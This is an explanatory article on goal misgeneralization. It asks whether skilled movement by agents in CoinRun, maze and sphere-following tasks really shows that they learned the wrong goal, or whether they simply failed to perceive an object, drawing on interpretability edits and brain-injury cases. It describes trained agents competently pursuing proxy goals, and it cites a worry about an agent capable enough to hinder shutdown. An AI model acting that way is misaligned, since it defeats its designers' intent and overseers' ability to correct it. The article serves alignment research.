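# Competent Navigation as Evidence of Goal Misgeneralization

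## What is goal misgeneralization, and why is skilled movement taken as its sign?

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained artificial agent, in conditions unlike those of its training, still acts competently but works toward something other than what its designers trained it to achieve. The term comes from machine learning, and many of the clearest examples come from small video games and mazes. For example, an agent that learned to reach an object avoids every hazard but then goes straight past the object. Because the agent still moves well, researchers usually conclude that its abilities carried over to the new conditions but its goal did not.

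These agents learn by reinforcement learning. At each moment, the agent receives an observation, often just the image on a game screen, and takes an action, such as stepping or jumping. The designers assign a number, the reward, to the outcomes they want, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent over millions of steps so that it collects more reward. The result is a policy, a learned rule that turns observations into actions and is usually a neural network. The designers express their intended goal through the reward rather than writing it into the network, and training keeps whatever policy scores well.

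### The coin at the end of the level

Much of the discussion concerns CoinRun, a simple platform game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced it to measure how well agents handle levels they have never seen. The agent's character starts at the far left of each level, and a single coin, the only source of reward, lies at the far right. Stationary and moving obstacles lie between them and kill the character on contact. A level ends when the character dies, when it takes the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. Software generates the levels, varying the number and size of their sections and the frequency of obstacles, so an agent trained on enough levels cannot rely on memorized routes. The agent receives a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, centred on its character.

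*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a later version that takes skill to play well. It has stationary saws, enemies that pace back and forth, and chasms. It also removes the readout of the character's speed that the first version displayed in the image, which makes the game much harder.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested it on levels where the coin was at a random, reachable spot. The agent dodged the hazards and reached the end of the level, but often skipped the coin.

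Moving the coin is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it is tested in. The shift is narrow because only the coin's position has changed, while the saws and chasms are the same. The training levels had varied in almost everything except that position, so the agent had practised dodging in many layouts but had never needed to look for a coin anywhere but at the end.

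In those training levels, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned exactly the same reward. Reaching the right-hand end is a proxy goal, which *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines as a goal that calls for much the same behaviour as the true goal in most training situations but radically different behaviour in some new ones. The paper gives the example of a mouse in a maze where the cheese usually lies in the top-left corner. Going to that corner nearly always gets the mouse the cheese, but fails if the cheese is moved.

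They also show that training can accept a policy that pursues a proxy if the proxy and the intended goal differ on few enough training levels. Suppose the total reward on a level always lies between 0 and 1, and the two goals differ on a fraction α of the training levels. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the others, so its average shortfall is at most α. Real training never finds the perfect policy, only one whose average reward is within some margin ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, the proxy-following policy counts as a success, and its score doesn't reveal that it follows the proxy. In the CoinRun training levels, α was zero. The result establishes that such a policy is possible, but which policy emerges depends on what is easiest to learn with the given network and training algorithm.

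### Skill and aim as separate things

The idea that an agent could remain skilled while pursuing an unintended aim predates the experiments. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) imagined an agent that earns reward for reaching a door in a maze, where every door in training happens to be red. In new mazes with blue doors and a few red objects that are not doors, the agent might navigate reliably to the doors, or just as reliably to the red objects. Their general worry was a system whose "capabilities might generalize while its objective does not."

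*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019), a short note that grew out of the same project, proposed scoring capabilities and alignment separately, instead of the usual single measure of how well a system keeps working in new conditions. A system whose capabilities do not carry over to new conditions breaks, while one whose capabilities carry over but whose objective does not will competently achieve the wrong thing. Mikulik conceded that there was not yet an obvious way to measure either axis.

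The first demonstrations distinguished goal failures from capability failures by observing the agent's behavior. In CoinRun, the experimenters counted a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck, and a goal failure when it missed the coin but reached the end of the level. The forum post that announced these results, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), used an older name for the phenomenon; the current name comes from Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) also does not count agents that break or act randomly as examples. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) still uses this criterion, describing an agent that performs competently in unfamiliar conditions while pursuing goals its designers did not intend.

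All these researchers care about the distinction because they think competent failure is more dangerous. Langosco and colleagues argue that incompetence causes accidents, whereas an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. Mikulik's example is an agent capable enough to hinder attempts to shut it down, and for some systems Mikulik would prefer total confusion to that. Shah and colleagues took an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order by following a partner that knew the order, then swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the new partner faithfully and accumulated negative reward, whereas standing still or wandering at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.

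This argument depends on the agent's skill serving the wrong goal, so that more skill brings more harm. It is weaker when the agent merely failed to notice something, because better perception would then help it do what its designers wanted.

### From good movement to a wrong goal

Shah summarized the standard reading of CoinRun in a comment on the 2021 post, writing that the agent still avoids obstacles and enemies, so "its capabilities are robust, but its objective is not." In another comment on the post, Jacob Hilton had "no doubt" that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level.

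The reasoning works by elimination. The agent earned little reward, so either its capabilities or its goal failed to carry over. Its skilled movement is taken to show that its capabilities are intact, so the goal must have failed to carry over. This argument holds only if skilled movement is evidence of every ability the task requires, including picking out the coin. An agent that times its jumps over a saw gives some evidence that it registers saws, but it may not register a coin on a platform halfway through the level.

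The examples researchers use to illustrate capability failure make it easy to overlook failures that affect only part of what an agent perceives. In slides for their paper, Langosco and colleagues produce a capability failure by changing the contrast of the agent's input image. Shah and colleagues flip their agent's observations upside down, and it gets stuck near the top of the map. Both changes affect everything the agent sees, and it stops acting competently. Neither example tests what happens when an agent fails to perceive one kind of object but perceives the rest, which could be called selective blindness. Such an agent might still move skillfully, and by the usual criterion it would then have a goal problem.

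Langosco and colleagues come close to describing such an agent. Their introduction first illustrates goal misgeneralization with an agent that "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere" and competently navigates to the wrong place. Not recognizing a coin is a perceptual failure. Later they attribute the same behaviour to the agent's goal, saying it has learned "move right" instead of "move to the coin". The earlier sentence may just be loosely worded, but an agent could fit either description without fitting the other.

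*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also blurs the same distinction. It studies agents that propose targets and then evaluate them, and it equates reducing hallucinated targets with reducing goal misgeneralization. But a hallucinated target seems at least as much a false belief about the world as a wrong goal.

### Three explanations of the skipped coin

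According to the wrong-goal explanation, the agent registers the coin but has learned to pursue the right-hand end of the level instead. There are good reasons to believe this. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that offer more frequent guidance. "Keep heading right" is very simple, and it works from the first step, before any coin comes into view. They acknowledge that other objectives could explain the behaviour, and they test one, an attraction to the tall wall at the end. But that attraction would also be a goal, so ruling it out leaves open whether the agent distinguished the coin from its surroundings at all.

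On the missed-object explanation, the agent does not register the displaced coin, or does not register it as the thing it was trained to reach. The same correlation that allows the proxy goal to develop would also allow this failure. If the coin always sits beside the end wall in training, a network can detect only coins beside walls, or barely detect coins at all, without being penalized on any training level. It might then treat a coin on a mid-level platform as part of the background. jbkjr and Langosco found a hint of something like this when they looked inside a CoinRun network, whose coin detection seemed to depend on context.

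The remaining possibility is that the agent follows simple reactions (jump when a saw is near, otherwise press right) and has no goal in any useful sense. Hubinger and colleagues had already made an argument that supports this view. They note that a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without trying to, because a human designer did the optimizing. Similarly, most organisms, such as plants, follow heuristics that evolution selected. We can always infer a "behavioral objective" from what a thing's behaviour appears to optimize, but a bottle cap's objective may just be to behave like a bottle cap. Shah and colleagues partly agree, since their definition does not require the model to represent a goal or want to pursue it. Langosco and colleagues set a stricter standard and propose a formal test of whether behaviour is goal-directed.

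The reactive reading deserves to be taken seriously in CoinRun. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, wrote a script that chooses at random between moving right and two rightward diagonals. Without any input from the screen, it collected displaced coins nearly as often as their trained agent did. They still concluded that the trained agent was pursuing the right-hand end of the level, but the comparison shows that an agent can pick up a coin along its way without aiming for it.

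Other agents behave less like reflex machines. Brown and Young trained agents to reach one object in a maze, such as a red cross, or two different objects in successive stages of training, and then offered them pairs of objects, many of them unfamiliar. They scored each object for each agent and used the scores to predict which object the agent would reach more often in pairs held back from the scoring. The predictions were right about 90 percent of the time. That looks like a stable ranking of preferences, which nothing in the training required. But the scores could equally reflect how strongly the network detects each object, especially since the agents' choices tended to follow shape more than colour.

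The explanations do differ on what would happen if an experimenter could make the agent recognize the displaced coin as the rewarded object. An agent that had only failed to recognize the coin should turn aside and take it, while an agent with the wrong goal should keep running. If the agent is a bundle of reactions, the outcome depends on whether training attached any response to coins. More than one explanation may also hold for the same agent, because a policy that aims for the end wall doesn't need to detect coins and may never have learned to. Such an agent would fail to recognize the coin, but making it recognize the coin would not change its behavior.

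## What does competent navigation rule out?

The argument that the CoinRun agent has the wrong goal relies on the agent's skilled movement as evidence. An observation favors one explanation over another only if it is more probable if the first is true than if the second is. The probability of the observation if an explanation is true is called that explanation's likelihood, and when two explanations have the same likelihood, the observation does not help decide between them.

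The table below applies this to an agent that skips a displaced coin. It compares the wrong-goal explanation, the missed-object explanation and general breakdown, in which the agent can no longer make sense of its surroundings. All the numbers are invented. In the example, a researcher initially considers the three equally probable, then watches the agent dodge every hazard and reach the end of the level without touching the coin.

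| Explanation | Probability before watching | Likelihood of a skilled run past the coin | Probability after watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | 33% | 90% | 51% |
| Missed object | 33% | 85% | 48% |
| General breakdown | 33% | 2% | 1% |

The last column is each starting probability multiplied by its likelihood, then divided by the sum of the three products. The run nearly eliminates breakdown as an explanation, raising the odds of a wrong goal against breakdown from even to 45 to 1. But the odds of a wrong goal against a missed object hardly change, going from even to about 1.06 to 1.

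The 85 percent for the missed-object explanation is high because there is usually no coin in view early in a training level, and the agent had to learn to head right and dodge hazards anyway. If it fails to register a displaced coin, its situation is much like that one, and it should behave the same way. The slightly lower figure allows for the chance that an object it doesn't recognize would disrupt its navigation.

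A researcher may have other reasons to favour the wrong-goal explanation, such as the simplicity of "keep heading right", but those reasons belong in the starting probabilities. Someone who starts at 3 to 1 in favour of a wrong goal ends at about 3.2 to 1 after the run, so nearly all of their confidence came from the starting odds.

Watching more levels helps less than one might expect, because nobody knows these likelihoods to within five percentage points. If they were 90 and 85 percent, fifty independent runs would raise even odds to about 17 to 1, but swapping them would give 17 to 1 the other way. The runs are also not independent, because the same network produces all of them. Movement would be much better evidence if it depended on the coin, for example if the agent regularly steered around it.

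### What skill does exclude

Skilled movement rules out general corruption of the agent's senses, like the altered contrast in the slides by Langosco and colleagues. If an agent still times its jumps over saws, it has not lost its sight in that way. But a milder change in contrast might hide the coin and leave the saws visible, and the agent would then dodge as well as before. Experimenters can also create this selective blindness by editing a network.

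Skill in unfamiliar levels also rules out memorized sequences of actions. Langosco and colleagues note that when training levels vary too little, reinforcement learning agents tend to memorize simple action sequences that work in those levels and fail elsewhere. In a new CoinRun level, a fixed series of jumps would soon run the character into a saw. An agent that repeatedly survives new layouts must be adjusting its actions to what it observes.

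The last alternative is that the agent acts randomly. The coin count alone would not exclude this, as Armstrong and colleagues showed with a random script, but well-timed jumps on level after level are much harder to produce by chance.

In each of these cases, the agent's skill shows that it detects the things it has to respond to as it moves. Jumping over a saw is little evidence of whether it detects a coin, because the jump would have succeeded either way.

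### One agent, two failures

Shah and colleagues made the same trained agent fail in two different ways, which allows an unusually clean comparison. The agent, which learned to visit spheres by following a partner, comes from *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* by Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022), who wanted an agent that could learn a task by watching someone else do it.

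The agent navigates a simulated three-dimensional world with bumpy ground, obstacles and several coloured spheres. It earns 1 point for entering the correct next sphere in a hidden cyclic order and loses 1 point for entering a wrong one. The first sphere it enters always earns a point. The agent can follow the order in either direction, so with five spheres a random guess at the order is right one time in twelve. In training, the partner was a scripted bot that vanished partway through an episode, so the agent had to follow it and then remember the route.

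The agent senses the world through a 14 by 14 grid of rays. Each ray returns what it hits (terrain, an obstacle, a sphere or another player), the distance and, for spheres, the colour. The network also receives the reward from the previous step.

Bhoopchand and colleagues tested the agent on worlds held out from training to rule out memorized routes. They estimated that even a coarse grid allows 53,130 placements of five spheres, while training on flat, empty worlds of the relevant size used at most 50. An agent that successfully crosses a new world is therefore almost certainly not replaying a route from training.

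In the first failure, Shah and colleagues flipped the agent's view and it got stuck, which they classed as a failure of capability. In the second, they did not alter its senses but paired it with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. They ran 100 episodes with each kind of partner, in worlds 32 metres square with obstacles and five spheres. The agent skilfully followed the anti-expert around the obstacles, and they classed this as goal misgeneralization, with imitating the demonstration as the unintended goal.

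An agent whose senses had failed as they did under the flip could not have kept up with a partner on difficult ground. The agent kept up with the anti-expert, so it was registering the terrain, the obstacles and the partner.

Competent navigation is much weaker evidence that the agent was keeping track of the spheres. The partner's route runs through them, so an agent that copied the route would enter each sphere even if it ignored them. Bhoopchand and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether their agent remembers a path through space or an order of spheres. They suggest testing this by moving the spheres when the partner vanishes. An agent that had memorized a path would then go to the old locations, and one that had memorized an order would go to the new ones.

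### Did the agent register its penalties?

Shah and colleagues argue that the agent had the information it needed to correct itself. Its observations included its past reward, so in principle it could easily have worked out that it was visiting the wrong spheres. They describe the intended behaviour as following the anti-expert until the first penalty, then exploring to find the right order.

But a network can receive a signal without using it, as happened in the original experiments. Bhoopchand and colleagues normally gave their agents an extra training task, predicting where the partner was. They also trained an agent without this task. Its rays still detected the partner, but it ignored other players and behaved as if it were alone. The researchers then trained a probe, a small model that tries to read a fact from a network's internal activity, to tell whether the partner was present.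 The probe did well on agents trained with the extra task and poorly on the agent trained without it, whose network had encoded little about the partner.

Some evidence bears on whether the agent registered the penalties. Bhoopchand and colleagues found a unit in the agent's memory that becomes active when the agent enters a sphere and stays active until it leaves. This unit responded less strongly when the agent lost a point while alone, but penalties did not have this effect when the partner was present.

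Information about penalties reaches the agent's memory, at least when the agent is alone. In the situation that Shah and colleagues tested, where the partner stays throughout, the one unit known to reflect penalties stops reflecting them. That looks more like a failure to register penalties than indifference to them. But the evidence is thin, because it covers only one unit out of 512 and a handful of plotted episodes, and other units may have carried the information.

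Another observation by Bhoopchand and colleagues suggests the opposite. In one episode, the bot showed the agent a wrong route and then vanished, and the agent kept repeating the wrong route alone. The unit responds to penalties when the agent is alone. If it did so in that episode, the agent registered the penalties and continued anyway.

Even so, the agent may not have learned any other way to act. It cannot solve the task if the partner is absent from the start. A version trained only in small, flat worlds with four spheres eventually learned to find the order by trial and error, which it could do only by using the reward signal. For their main agent, Bhoopchand and colleagues deliberately kept the training worlds hard enough that following a partner earned more reward than working alone. They also note that it had met only near-perfect partners, so it had little chance to learn that a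 penalty can mean the partner is wrong. An agent like this could detect every penalty, and even have the goal of avoiding them, but keep following because it had no other strategy. That would cast doubt on the classification, since Shah and colleagues require an agent to be capable of the intended task before its failure counts as goal misgeneralization.

The label "goal misgeneralization" therefore covers three possibilities. The agent may have ignored the penalties, failed to register them while following, or registered them without having learned how to respond. Its skilful following is about equally likely in all three cases.

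### Agents and devices

Skilled movement also doesn't rule out a system that merely reacts to its surroundings and has no goal. Langosco and colleagues try to rule this out with a formal test from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). The test builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can predict a falling stone from physics, but usually predict a person by asking what they believe and want. Orseau and colleagues turn these two ways of predicting into competing statistical models. In one, the system is a device, which is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and in the other it is an agent, whose actions serve a goal.

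The test starts from a recorded path, written τ, and a list of goals that might explain it. For each goal R, one works out how an agent pursuing that goal would move if it usually chose the best action and sometimes made a mistake. This gives the probability that such an agent would produce the recorded path. Averaging over all the goals, each weighted by its prior probability η(R), gives the agent mixture:

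p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R)

The device mixture is the same kind of average over simple rules d:

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d)

In the small grid that Orseau and colleagues used, a rule is a table that sets the next move based on the kind of square ahead and the last move. Even with only these two inputs, more than a hundred trillion tables are possible. If agents and devices are equally likely at the start, the probability that the path came from an agent is p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev), where p_agt and p_dev are the probabilities that an agent and a device, respectively, would produce that path.

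Orseau and colleagues tried this on several paths. A path that led straight to a coloured balloon was classified as an agent's. So was a path that took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, because simple reactions would rarely get there at all. A path that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device's, because the rule "turn right when facing a wall" predicts its moves better than a goal of avoiding walls does. A hundred random moves got a probability of 0.08 of coming from an agent.

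Under Langosco and colleagues' proposed formal definition, a policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new environment and p_agt is greater than p_dev on average over its paths there. They checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid with four kinds of path. In the table, a lower negative log means the path is more probable under the mixture.

| Kind of path | How the path was made | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
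|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Shortest route from a random start to the usual goal square | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | Goal moved; shortest route to the old goal square | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | Random moves for 50 steps from a random start, unless the path meets the memorized route, which it then follows to the goal | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | Goal moved; shortest route to the new goal square | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

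The test distinguishes goal misgeneralization from capability failure, as intended. The misgeneralizing path is millions of times more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture. The capability failure scores 0.0674, close to the figure for random moves in the original work.

However, Langosco and colleagues generated each of these paths with a rule, not a trained network. To match what their trained maze agents had done, they drew the misgeneralizing path as the shortest route to the square where the goal used to be. No agent had to look at the grid and recognize or overlook the goal. The result therefore shows that the calculation can distinguish a direct route from aimless wandering, but it is not evidence about what a real agent perceives.

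The test would have the same limitation with real agents. Two networks might both go straight to the old square, one detecting the moved goal but passing it by, and the other never detecting it. If they took the same path through the same grid, both would score 0.9999, because the calculation uses only the path and its surroundings. The test compares goal-directed movement with simple reactions, and an agent that fails to detect the goal object can be just as goal-directed as one that detects it but doesn't pursue it.

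Adding beliefs to the list of hypotheses would not by itself solve this problem. Orseau and colleagues' general theory already allows an agent to have an imperfect model of its environment, although their worked examples give the agent a correct map. The expanded list could include an agent that wants the goal object and believes it is still in the old place. But that agent would take the same route as one that just wants to reach the old place. Every path of this kind would fit both hypotheses equally well, so the choice between them would again depend on the prior weights.

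Langosco and colleagues concede that choosing a sensible prior over goals is hard and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments. They carried it out only for the gridworld, and judged the CoinRun agent to be goal-directed by watching what it did.

### A stuck agent with the same label

Researchers have not always required even competence when using the term "goal misgeneralization." *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) presents a case study in detecting goal misgeneralization in which the agent does not stay competent. The paper introduces a way to train policies that people can read. Each policy is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the observation that ends in an action.

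The case study uses DistShift, a small gridworld in which the agent must avoid lava and reach a goal square. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree solved this version consistently. But the researchers read the tree and found it had learned little more than to keep an empty square on its left, which amounts to following the wall, and to avoid stepping into lava. It had not learned how to get around lava. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck.

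By the usual criterion, this is a capability failure. The paper's own definition requires robust skills, and this agent's skill fails when the lava moves. Shah and colleagues set a stricter standard for their own examples, in which the agent should visibly keep clear capabilities and perform some non-trivial task almost perfectly in the new setting. A stuck agent meets neither condition. It would probably also fail the agents-and-devices test, since that test classified Orseau and colleagues' wall-following path as a device, but nobody seems to have run the calculation on this policy.

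The paper appears to use the label because the tree had not captured the intended task. That is also true of almost any agent that fails in new conditions, and using the term so broadly removes the contrast with capability failure that made it useful. Marton's doctoral thesis, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), again includes the case study under the title "Detecting Goal Misgeneralization".

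The case is still useful because the researchers could read the policy rather than infer it from movement. They report that the original tree follows walls and avoids lava, and that its decisions do not depend on the goal square. It reached the goal reliably in training because following the wall led there. When they retrained the tree with the goal and lava in random positions, it learned to identify the goal and walk into it, and it solved the new layouts.

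## Can an agent move skilfully without recognizing objects?

The decision tree reached its goal by following the wall, without using any information about the goal square, but only in one small room that never changed. The explanation that the agent failed to register the coin it skipped needs a stronger precedent, in which an agent moves well through unfamiliar layouts but fails to register something in front of it. The closest match is a CoinRun network that researchers edited by hand. Simulated agents without vision and people with certain brain injuries show other ways in which movement and recognition can operate separately.

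### Making a CoinRun agent blind to saws

In 2020 a team of interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, tried to remove a skilled CoinRun agent's ability to detect one kind of hazard. They had trained the agent for about two billion time steps on the original game, and it failed fewer than one level in a hundred. Its network has no memory and takes a single image as input. It has two outputs, an actor that chooses the next action and a critic that estimates future reward. The coin is the only reward, so the critic's estimate is roughly the probability that the agent will finish the level.

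The team first had to find where the network represents buzzsaws. They used the third of its five convolutional layers, which scan the image for local features, because activity there was the easiest to match to objects in the game. This layer produces 32 numbers for each position in the image. For a few thousand game images, the team calculated how much each number raised or lowered the critic's estimate, then searched for a few patterns that accounted for most of these effects. One pattern corresponded to buzzsaws and another to enemies moving left.

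They then changed the weights of the next layer so that it ignored the chosen pattern. If a is the activity at some position and v is the pattern, the next layer now in effect receives

a′ = a − (v·a / ‖v‖²) v

This subtracts the part of the activity that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. The actor and the critic both depend on this layer, so the edit affects the agent's choices as well as its estimates.

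The team ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused each failure. The table gives the percentage of levels failed.

| Agent | Buzzsaws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited to ignore left-moving enemies | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
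| Original, with buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

After the first edit, the agent failed because of saws about 34 times as often, but it dodged enemies as well as before. The second edit made failures caused by left-moving enemies about 29 times as common without affecting how well the agent dodged saws. It also increased collisions with right-moving enemies, perhaps because enemies can turn around after the agent has failed to detect them. The team found no other measurable effect on the agent's abilities. General clumsiness can't explain these results, since each edit preserved the skill that the other damaged.

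This selective blindness is hard to spot by watching the agent. The agent that ignored saws still finished about 87 percent of its levels, and an observer would have seen nothing wrong on most of them.

The last row of the table comes from an invisible-object control, in which the team removed the saws from the agent's view but kept them deadly. The unedited agent then failed on 32.20 percent of levels because of saws, which is the rate expected from an agent completely blind to them. Invisibility raised failures by 31.83 percentage points and the edit raised them by 12.39, so by this measure the edit made the agent about 39 percent blind to saws. Repeating the edit increased this to about 50 percent at most before other abilities suffered. The team concluded that the network must have other ways of detecting saws. Removing any single "detector" that researchers find in a network may likewise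 leave the agent able to detect the object by other means.

In the control, where saws were invisible, the agent still finished about 68 percent of levels, compared with about 99 percent when it could see them. One success is therefore weak evidence that an agent sees saws. An agent that can't see them would have about a 2 percent chance of finishing ten levels in a row, compared with 93 percent for one that can, so ten straight successes would favour sight by about 46 to 1. Repetition helps here because an unseen saw can kill the agent. It wouldn't help with coins, because an agent that doesn't see them comes to no harm and can keep making skilled runs indefinitely.

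Smaller perceptual errors occurred without editing. In one failure, an enemy hid a saw by passing in front of it while the agent was in mid-air. The network has no memory, so the saw did not influence its actions while hidden, and by the time the saw reappeared the agent could not avoid it. In another case, the network mistook the agent's crouching figure for a saw. The critic's estimate fell from 94 to 85 percent for one time step, too briefly to affect the agent's behaviour.

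The edits show that a network of this kind can stop tracking one type of object and still play well. Because the researchers caused this failure deliberately, the edits don't show that ordinary training ever causes it.

### Finding a way without seeing anything

Agents can also learn to navigate without ever being able to recognize objects. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents that could sense only their own motion in virtual copies of real houses. At the start of each episode, the agent received the coordinates of a goal relative to its starting point, such as five metres north and two metres west. It could step forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. An episode succeeded if the agent stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal.

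In houses they had never entered, the blind agents succeeded 95.1 percent of the time, sometimes after hundreds of actions and more than 25 metres of travel. An agent with a depth camera, trained on a larger set of houses, succeeded 94 percent of the time. The blind agents took longer routes. Their efficiency score, which compares each path with the shortest one and counts failures as zero, was 62.9 percent, against 83 percent for the agent with the camera.

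The blind agents navigated partly by following walls. An agent that can't see obstacles finds them only by bumping into them, and these agents spent most of each episode near a wall. They had no collision sensor either, but a step forward that produces less movement than usual suggests a collision. Wijmans and colleagues trained a probe on the agents' internal activity, and it identified collisions with 98 percent accuracy. Just 10 of the network's 3,072 units were enough for 96 percent accuracy.

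Memory mattered even more. Agents restricted to the current observation almost never reached the goal, and performance kept improving until agents could remember about a thousand past steps, or 89 metres of travel. The memory also held something like a map. When a second agent started with the memory a first agent had built up on its way to the goal, the efficiency score on the same journey rose to 85 percent. The second agent skipped the first one's detours and often took more direct routes.

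None of this requires the agent to recognize its destination. The network receives the goal's coordinates and the agent's own position and heading, which together determine the goal's distance and direction. The agent stops when its position matches the goal's. If a lamp had marked every training goal, the agent would have reached the lamp each time without registering it. If someone had then moved the lamp but left the coordinates unchanged, the agent would have travelled competently to the lamp's old location.

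A CoinRun agent receives no coordinates, but the right-hand end of the level works in a similar way, since the agent can reach it by continuing in one direction. The comparison fails for hazards. The blind agents could safely learn about walls by touching them, but a CoinRun level ends the first time the agent touches a saw. A CoinRun agent therefore needs some vision to survive, but it may not need to be able to pick out a coin.

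### Patients who act on what they cannot identify

A person can lose the ability to recognize objects and keep much of the ability to act on them. The best-known example is a woman known in the literature as D.F. In 1988, when she was 34, carbon monoxide from a badly vented water heater nearly killed her. *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* (Whitwell, Milner and Goodale, 2014) describes the result as a profound visual form agnosia, an inability to identify things by their shape. She could still see colours and textures fairly well, but she could not tell a square block from an oblong one of the same area.

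*A Neurological Dissociation Between Perceiving Objects and Grasping Them* (Goodale, Milner and colleagues, 1991) compared what D.F. could judge with what she could do with her hand. Milner (2017) describes the tests in *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* In one, D.F. faced a slot set at different angles. She could not match a plaque to the slot's angle while keeping her arm still, but she turned it accurately when posting it through the slot.

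In another test, D.F. reached for blocks of different widths. Healthy people open their finger and thumb wider for wider objects, and the opening is largest about three-quarters of the way to the object. D.F. did this normally. But when she had to show a block's width with her finger and thumb without reaching for it, her answers were unrelated to its actual width.

Milner reports that when D.F. picks up tools and cutlery, she opens and turns her hand correctly but makes mistakes in gripping them for use. She registers the object well enough to grasp it but doesn't recognize what it is. Under the missed-object explanation, an agent could fail in a similar way with a coin.

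Her skill also depends on quite simple information. After a two-second delay, her grip no longer matched the object she had seen, whereas healthy people's still did after 30 seconds. When she posted a T-shaped object into a T-shaped opening, she succeeded about half the time, and her errors were almost always close to 90 degrees. Milner infers that she could use the angle of one edge but could not combine two edges into a shape.

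Milner and Goodale explained D.F.'s case by distinguishing two pathways in the brain. The ventral stream runs towards the temporal lobe and supports recognition and conscious perception. The dorsal stream runs towards the parietal lobe and guides movement from moment to moment. They argued that D.F. had lost much of the ventral stream but kept most of the dorsal stream.

### Disputes over D.F.

In one of several challenges to this account, Himmelbach and colleagues compared D.F.'s early results with those of 20 new healthy participants. Whitwell and colleagues report that her grip on rectangular blocks was within the normal range, but that she was slightly worse than the healthy participants at posting cards and chose poorer places to grip irregular, pebble-like shapes. Her perception was still far more impaired than her actions, though the gap was smaller than it had first appeared.

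Thomas Schenk argued that D.F. relied on touch to compensate for her poor vision. When he showed her a block in a mirror and had her reach behind the mirror, where there was nothing to hold, her grip no longer matched the block's width. Whitwell and colleagues replied that people who reach for something they can't touch are only pretending to grasp it, which D.F. could not do because she could not perceive the block's shape. They repeated the test with a real block behind the mirror that stayed the same width while the visible one changed. D.F.'s grip followed the visible block even though the one she touched was always the same width, which is good evidence that vision was guiding her hand.

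The slot test is open to more serious doubt. Hesse, Bonnesen and colleagues (2021), in *Card posting does not rely on visual orientation*, propose that people post a card by keeping its edges clear of the slot's edges, which brings the card to the right angle without their having to process the angle itself. They tested this using the fact that people judge vertical and horizontal lines more accurately than slanted ones. Healthy participants showed this bias when they matched a card to the slot's angle but not when they posted it, even after a delay. Under the two-pathway account, the bias should have appeared in delayed posting, because delayed actions are supposed to draw on the ventral stream.

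If they are right, the slot test doesn't show that D.F. could use the slot's orientation for action. Observers inferred that she had this information because she completed a task that seemed to need it, but the distances between edges would have been enough. Inferring that an agent recognizes coins because it completes CoinRun levels carries the same risk.

D.F.'s brain damage is also less confined than the original account implied. *Pointing in Visual Periphery* examined whether her dorsal stream was intact. In *Impaired peripheral reaching and on-line corrections in patient DF*, Rossit, Harvey and colleagues confirmed that she reaches inaccurately for targets away from where she is looking, and found that she struggles to correct a reach quickly when the target moves. Both problems are typical of dorsal damage, and Rossit and colleagues conclude that D.F. is no longer a suitable single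 case for testing the separation of perception and action.

That conclusion matters a great deal for theories of the brain but less for the narrower point here. D.F. could reach accurately for stationary targets when she was free to look at them, and she adjusted her grip to the widths of blocks she could not tell apart. Both findings hold even if her dorsal stream was damaged.

### Walking past obstacles without visual cortex

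The case of a man known as T.N. concerns navigation more directly. When he was 52, two strokes 36 days apart destroyed the visual cortex on both sides of his brain, according to *Neural correlates of body and face perception following bilateral destruction*. *Looming sensitive cortical regions without V1 input* describes a vision test in which he could not report any of the small white circles that appeared at 64 positions in front of him.

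*Intact navigation skills after bilateral loss of striate cortex* (2008) describes a video of a blind man walking the length of a corridor and skilfully turning around the barriers in his way. Scientific American's *Blind man "sees," cruising through obstacle course without a hitch* reports that the obstacles included boxes and chairs and that he did not bump into any of them. The researchers attribute this to visual pathways that bypass the primary visual cortex, though they could not determine which ones.

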